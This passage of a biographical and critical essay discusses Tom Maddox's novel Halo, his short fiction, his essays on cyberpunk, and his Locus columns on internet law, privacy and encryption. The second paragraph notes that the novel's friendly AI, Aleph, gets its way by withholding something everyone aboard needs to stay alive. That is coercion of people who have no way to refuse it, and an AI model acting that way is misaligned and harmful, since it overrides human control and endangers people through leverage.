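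Wexelblat took the main theme to be what personhood means for humans and machines, and the plot supports this. Chapman loses his body, but his friends still treat him as Chapman. The memex starts as equipment and becomes a companion. A customer on desertcart saw a Buddhist idea in the novel, that separate selves matter less than what they have in common, and one chapter is called "Your Buddha Nature". The last chapter is called "Byzantium", probably after W. B. Yeats, whose poem "Sailing to Byzantium" has an old man longing to leave his dying body and become a golden bird. These titles and events suggest a broad idea of what counts as a person, though Maddox may not have believed it.

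The same customer called *Halo* the flip side of *Neuromancer* because it shows humans and friendly AIs cooperating. That description fits most of the book but plays down the ending, in which Aleph gets its way by withdrawing something that everyone aboard needs to stay alive, including people who had no part in the quarrel. Aleph is friendly, but it has so much power that nobody aboard can refuse it.

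### What reviewers made of it

Kirkus reviewed the novel two months before publication, calling it "mediocre in every respect" and saying it was impossible to tell whether Maddox had talent. Most of the review is plot summary. It calls Gonzales a freelancer, as the blurb does, so the reviewer may not have read the book very closely.

Publishers Weekly found the mixture of virtual reality, artificial intelligence and mystical philosophy in *Halo* (1991) provocative and praised the imagery in the scenes inside the computer. But it said the tension was uneven, the characters' motives were unclear, and Maddox fell back on vague mysticism where he needed specific ideas about intelligence. Wexelblat, who had followed Maddox's short stories for years, was friendlier but puzzled by how simple the novel's plot was. He thought it extremely literary, more Byron than Gibson, and kept waiting for a villain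 to jump out. He enjoyed the detours into mathematics and hallucinogenic mushrooms but found the ending predictable.

The SF Encyclopedia is more favorable, calling the novel "intermittently hectic, but charged with energy" and describing it as an intense contemplation of the nature of AI. Publishers Weekly seems more accurate about the AI theme. The one paragraph in "Snake-Eyes" about thoughts about other thoughts contains a more definite idea about machine consciousness than any these reviewers reported finding in the novel.

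Readers liked the novel more than Kirkus did, and voted it fifth among first novels in the 1992 *Locus* poll. Later readers have disagreed about it. In 2007 a ManyBooks user complained of long descriptions, a sudden marriage, and a scheme between Aleph and the memex that Maddox never explains. The admirer on desertcart thought it masterful, but admitted that it reads like a very long short story.

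### "Gravity's Angel"

Maddox's last story, "Gravity's Angel" (1992), had little to do with Aleph or cyberpunk. It concerns the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator then under construction in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993. Omni (1992) published the story in its November issue, which also had a feature on the hacker counterculture. Maddox later added a note explaining that the story belongs to a future in which the funding continued, whereas the real world got "a large, mostly empty tunnel beneath the Texas plains". He also wrote that all stories take place in alternate realities, and cited the physicist David Deutsch for the possibility that there are infinitely many.

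Dozois put "Gravity's Angel" in his annual anthology for 1993, and the desertcart admirer called it his favourite short science fiction of all time. When Dozois and Jack Dann reprinted "Spirit of the Night" in their 1996 anthology *Hackers*, they described *Halo* as well received and said Maddox was working on a new novel, but he never published one.

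## What did he write about cyberpunk and the internet, and how did he publish it?

Maddox published much more nonfiction than fiction. *Tom Maddox*, the Author Wars bibliography, lists about 28 essays and columns, compared with about ten stories. He began with criticism of his friends' books, then wrote about cyberpunk as a movement, and by the end of 1992 was writing mostly about the internet.

### Essays on Gibson and Sterling

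"Cobra, She Said: An Interim Report on the Fiction of William Gibson" was probably Maddox's first critical essay. It most likely appeared in 1986 in *Fantasy Review*, which also printed a letter from Maddox that summer. The word "interim" fit, since Gibson was only then publishing his second novel. The title seems to come from an early scene in *Neuromancer* in which Case needs a weapon and an old woman in a shop sells him a telescoping steel whip called a cobra. The essay's Romanian translator evidently thought so too, and changed "she" to "the old woman".

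His other early essay, *The Wars of the Coin's Two Halves* (1988), is about Bruce Sterling's Mechanist/Shaper stories, set in a future solar system where two factions are no longer human in the ordinary sense. The Shapers redesign themselves through genetics and psychological training, while the Mechanists use software and artificial body parts. Maddox's title presents the factions as two sides of one coin, which suits the stories because both accept remaking themselves and fight only over the method. The subject was close to his own fiction, and George Jordan of "Snake-Eyes" would fit in among the Mechanists.

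The essay ran alongside "In a Distant Landscape" in *The Mississippi Review*, and Larry McCaffery later reprinted it in *Storming the Reality Studio*, his casebook on cyberpunk and postmodern science fiction.

### "After the Deluge"

Maddox wrote his fullest account of cyberpunk, *After the Deluge* (1992), for librarians. R. Bruce Miller and Milton T. Wolf included it in *Thinking Robots, an Aware Internet, and Cyberpunk Librarians*, a volume prepared for a library technology meeting in San Francisco during that summer's American Library Association conference.

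Maddox warned early on that anyone who defines a literary style enters contested territory, "where no one owns the truth". This applied especially to cyberpunk, which he would not firmly call a style ("if it is a style") or a movement ("if it is a movement"). He said he was writing from his own premises, interests and even prejudices. The warning was fair, since he had a minor part in cyberpunk and was a close friend of William Gibson, its leading figure.

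When *Neuromancer* came out in 1984, personal computers were beginning to appear on desks, universities and corporations were extending their networks, and some hackers were turning from nerds into people who broke into systems. Computers were also being built into carburettors and toasters, so people relied on them without seeing them. The mass media drew on all this, and the boundary between the real and the simulated became porous or, according to some theorists, collapsed. Maddox thought science fiction was ready for a new trend, and so were its marketers, who needed labels "like a vampire needs blood".

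Maddox and others who followed the field had already noticed Gibson's short stories, but he wrote that nobody, least of all Gibson, was ready for the effect of *Neuromancer*. The novel gave computer people the idea of cyberspace and made a kind of science fiction fashionable. Maddox gave a large part of the credit to Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), even though it had not drawn big audiences. When it won a Hugo, he heard its producer remark that perhaps someone would now go to see it. Both works were hard-boiled and full of sensuous detail. Neither showed the love of technology found in much of the "Golden Age" science fiction of the 1940s, or the fear of it found in the New Wave writing of the 1960s. Maddox thought they were so compelling that many people refused to accept anything different as cyberpunk.

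Sterling's role was to start arguments. Everyone who wrote for his fanzine *Cheap Truth* used a pseudonym, and Lewis Shiner's was "Sue Denim". Maddox described the articles as guerrilla raids on science fiction. The criticism was not always well aimed, but it annoyed some people and made others aware of each other. Then the editor Gardner Dozois called this loose group "cyberpunks". (Bruce Bethke had already used the word as the title of a 1983 story.) Sterling took up the label in columns, interviews and introductions, and challenged anyone who disagreed to say so. Maddox compared Gibson's success to a motor and Sterling's polemical intensity to the "driving wheel".

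After that, none of them could control the label. Within science fiction, some people applauded it, some booed, and some denied that it meant anything. Some of these people also profited from it. *People* magazine applied it to teenagers who committed crimes with modems. Others applied it to city hipsters who wore black and read *Mondo 2000*, a glossy magazine about technology and the counterculture. *The Wall Street Journal* and MTV ran features, and figures as different as Timothy Leary and David Bowie invoked Gibson. Maddox thought that much of the important activity was by then happening outside science fiction.

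Maddox had mixed feelings about the academics who had taken an interest in cyberpunk. He wrote that many of them hadn't read much science fiction and that they were often condescending, but that their presence implied cyberpunk deserved more serious attention than the rest of the field. His example was McCaffery's casebook, which included Maddox's own essay on Sterling, though he didn't mention this.

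By the end of the 1980s, people who had never liked cyberpunk were announcing its death with relief. Maddox compared them to a television reporter who stands among apple trees and says there is no orchard. He thought cyberpunk had spread so widely and changed so much that nobody could easily pick it out, as had happened with Romanticism and Surrealism. He also likened it to Tyrone Slothrop, the hero of Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow*, who gradually scatters until his friends can no longer find him.

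As evidence, he pointed to what had since happened to the idea of cyberspace. In May 1990 the University of Texas at Austin had hosted a conference on it. Michael Benedikt, who edited the papers, defined cyberspace as a multidimensional artificial reality generated by computers and carried by a global network. Benedikt admitted that it did not yet exist outside science fiction and the imaginations of a few thousand people. But he cited the industry's work on three-dimensional data, multimedia and virtual reality, and said one could argue that cyberspace was "now under construction". Maddox agreed. He called cyberpunk the "fictive voice" of the worldwide spread of information systems, and expected people to keep hearing it as long as that spread threatened to redefine them.

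The history in this essay is more convincing than the defence. Maddox explains well how a few friendships, one very successful book and a catchy word became a movement. But the example of cyberspace only shows that engineers had taken up one of Gibson's ideas, which they could have done even if the fiction had no new ideas left. Gibson had been baffled in 1989 by people trying to build it. And if cyberpunk survived by becoming impossible to identify, it is hard to say what would have counted as its death. Maddox had been thinking about this for at least a year, since the bibliography includes a French piece on a 1991 academic conference whose title is a question about whether cyberpunk is dead.

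### The *Locus* column

Maddox called his column "Reports from the Electronic Frontier". It covered everyday subjects such as word processors, according to the SF Encyclopedia, as well as cyberspace and the internet. The title recalls the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group founded in 1990, whose campaigns he urged readers to support.

He wrote about some of these subjects early. *I Sing the Text Electric, Part 1* and *Part 2*, from November and December 1992, were about hypertext, which is text with links that readers can follow in any order. The World Wide Web, a form of hypertext, then had only a few dozen servers. It had about 10,000 by December 1994, when *Locus* ran *Net Spiders on the World-Wide Web*. Spiders are programs that follow links from page to page and index what they find. *The Dark Side of the Net* and *The Community Machines* had come out that February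 and March.

His column for January 1993, *Cyberspace, Freedom, and the Law*, was about what rules would end up governing the new medium. He opened with questions such as whether copying something is stealing if the owner still has it, and when routine collection of data about people becomes an invasion of privacy. Maddox didn't think anyone could predict the answers, because nobody had predicted the technology. In the 1950s computers were giant machines kept in clean rooms and tended by "priests and acolytes", and by the 1990s they were in refrigerators and toys. But he thought earlier conflicts between technology and law could serve as a guide, and he chose radio as his example.

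American radio stations in the 1920s did more or less as they pleased. Their broadcasters included preachers and men selling goat glands to the elderly. Station owners asked the government to step in because their signals interfered with each other and they feared big companies such as RCA. The evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson broadcast on other stations' wavelengths until Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, shut her station down. She telegraphed him to call off his "minions of Satan", saying the Almighty could not be expected to abide by his "wave-length nonsense". In 1927 Congress set up a Federal Radio Commission with a staff of 20 and told it to regulate according to "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

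Maddox accepted that somebody had to deal with the interference, but he objected that this vague phrase let the commission and its successor, the FCC, also regulate what people said. Broadcasters therefore lost free speech protections that newspapers kept. The technical justification was a shortage of frequencies. FM, cable and data compression had since made that justification obsolete, but the rules stayed. He blamed bureaucratic self-interest and habit, because people who give up a freedom get used to doing without it and may be alarmed when someone tries to restore it. He used a phrase from chaos theory, "sensitive dependence on initial conditions", to describe how decisions made in the 1920s still shaped what Americans heard more than 60 years later.

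He overstated the loss, since American courts gave broadcasters weaker protection rather than none. He also found it hard to imagine that unregulated radio would have been any worse than regulated radio, which is odd because he had discussed the goat glands about a page earlier. Still, radio was a good comparison in 1993, when American law had not settled whether to treat the internet like a newspaper or like a television station. The Supreme Court considered that question in *Reno v. ACLU* in 1997. It declined to apply the broadcasting rules, partly because the internet had no comparable shortage of space, so the initial conditions for speech turned out better than Maddox had feared.

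He was more worried about privacy, and with better reason. He divided people into "us", who want to defend the Bill of Rights, and "them", whose idea of social order includes limiting it. The FBI wanted a law requiring telephone companies to build wiretapping into their digital systems and pass the cost on to customers. Maddox said the same argument would justify making everyone live in a house with glass walls and billing them for the glass. Congress passed a version of the FBI's proposal in 1994. He also expected salesmen and politicians to combine data about people's habits, find the most likely buyers for whatever they were selling, and tailor the pitch to each audience's prejudices, much as targeted online advertising later did.

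Encryption was one defence, and Maddox told readers to support the right to use it, since an ordinary desktop computer could scramble a file so thoroughly that even the National Security Agency would struggle to read it. Three months later the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held the keys. A column in Communications of the ACM (1993), a computing magazine, reported that a coalition of some 40 companies and organisations had sent the White House 118 tough questions. The columnist added that nobody with any sense would use the chip to hide wrongdoing.

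Maddox returned to the subject in June 1994 with *The Clipper Chip; Fear, Freedom, & the Singapore Question*. The Singapore question was probably whether people would trade liberty for order. Americans had argued about Singapore that spring because its courts had sentenced an American teenager to a caning. Gibson had also written a hostile article about the country for *Wired* the year before.

The July column, *Public Key Encryption & Pretty Good Privacy*, described an alternative that readers could use themselves, Phil Zimmermann's free program Pretty Good Privacy. Each user has two keys, one published and one secret. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the secret key can unlock it. Two strangers can therefore write to each other privately without first exchanging a secret, and without an agency holding copies of their secret keys.

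In January 1993 Maddox's main reason for hope was the personal computer. Many science fiction writers and readers had once feared what corporations and the state would do with mainframes, but computing power had ended up on people's desks and in their handbags. He wrote that technology kept giving "them" new ways to control people, but it also gave "us" ways to resist, and perhaps that would be enough. He did not consider that personal computers might supply much of the data he was worried about.

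He sounded less hopeful in 1994. Elon University, which collects early predictions about the internet, quotes "The Cultural Consequences of the Information Superhighway", an article by a Tom Maddox in that summer's *Wilson Quarterly*. He is almost certainly the same man, since he takes a similar view of free speech and uses television as the bad example. The worst future he could see was "500 channels of TV", a network on which people could receive information but not change it or pass it on. He thought this would produce a passive public that any competent spin doctor could manipulate. In another passage that Elon University quotes, he argues for protecting the speech that offends people most.

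In the article, Maddox also warned against the virtual world itself. He wrote that it is seductive because, unlike the material world, it promises to take whatever shape people wish. But love and mercy have their "natural homes" in the material world, and people who forgot this would neglect the suffering of others to entertain themselves. The warning is surprising from the author of *Halo*, in which a dying man lives on happily in a simulation. Maddox may have changed his mind in the three years between the two works, or he may have objected to virtual worlds as entertainment for healthy people but not as a refuge for the dying.

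### Putting his work online

Maddox published on the internet before he had a column about it. In February 1991, before the World Wide Web was open to the public, the first chapter of *Halo* ran in *Quanta*, a free science fiction magazine that Daniel Appelquist, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, distributed electronically. Maddox also wrote a very short story, "Florida", to fit on a bookmark for a convention.

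On 13 July 1992, soon after the librarians' conference, Maddox posted all of "After the Deluge" to the Usenet group alt.cyberpunk. People there could read his version of the movement's history for free and were likely to argue with it. He signed the post with a line from *Agrippa*, the Gibson poem he had been explaining to Usenet readers that April. He also put his email address at the end of his January 1993 *Locus* column so readers could write to him directly.

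Later he put a significant part of his fiction and nonfiction on his own website under a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission that lets others copy a work under stated conditions. He must have done this after December 2002, when the first of these licences came out. They generally require people to credit the author, and some also forbid selling or altering the work. It is unclear which version Maddox chose. He gave separate permission for the Spanish collection of 2020, which may mean that his licence did not cover translations, though the translator may have asked only out of politeness.

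Free ebook sites also carried his work. ManyBooks had *Halo* by 2007, and *Tom Maddox*, his page on epubBooks, offers both the novel and "Snake-Eyes". His only novel was by then more than 15 years old, so such sites probably brought in more new readers than bookshops did.

Little is known about what else he did online after 2000. A photograph shows him at the 2006 Internet Identity Workshop, a conference about how people prove who they are online and who controls the information about them. He had raised similar questions in *Locus* 13 years earlier, but it is unclear why he attended.

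It is also unclear whether his website is still up. Some of the essays have survived because other people copied them. The Cyberpunk Project, a website about the movement, kept a clean text of "After the Deluge". In April 2021 a blogger reposted *Cyberspace, Freedom, and the Law* with the typesetting codes for italics and bold still in it. But in one archive, the Usenet post of "After the Deluge" turns into gibberish while Maddox is listing the cyberpunks, continues with someone else's plans for virtual reality software, and returns to Maddox's essay partway through the last sentence.
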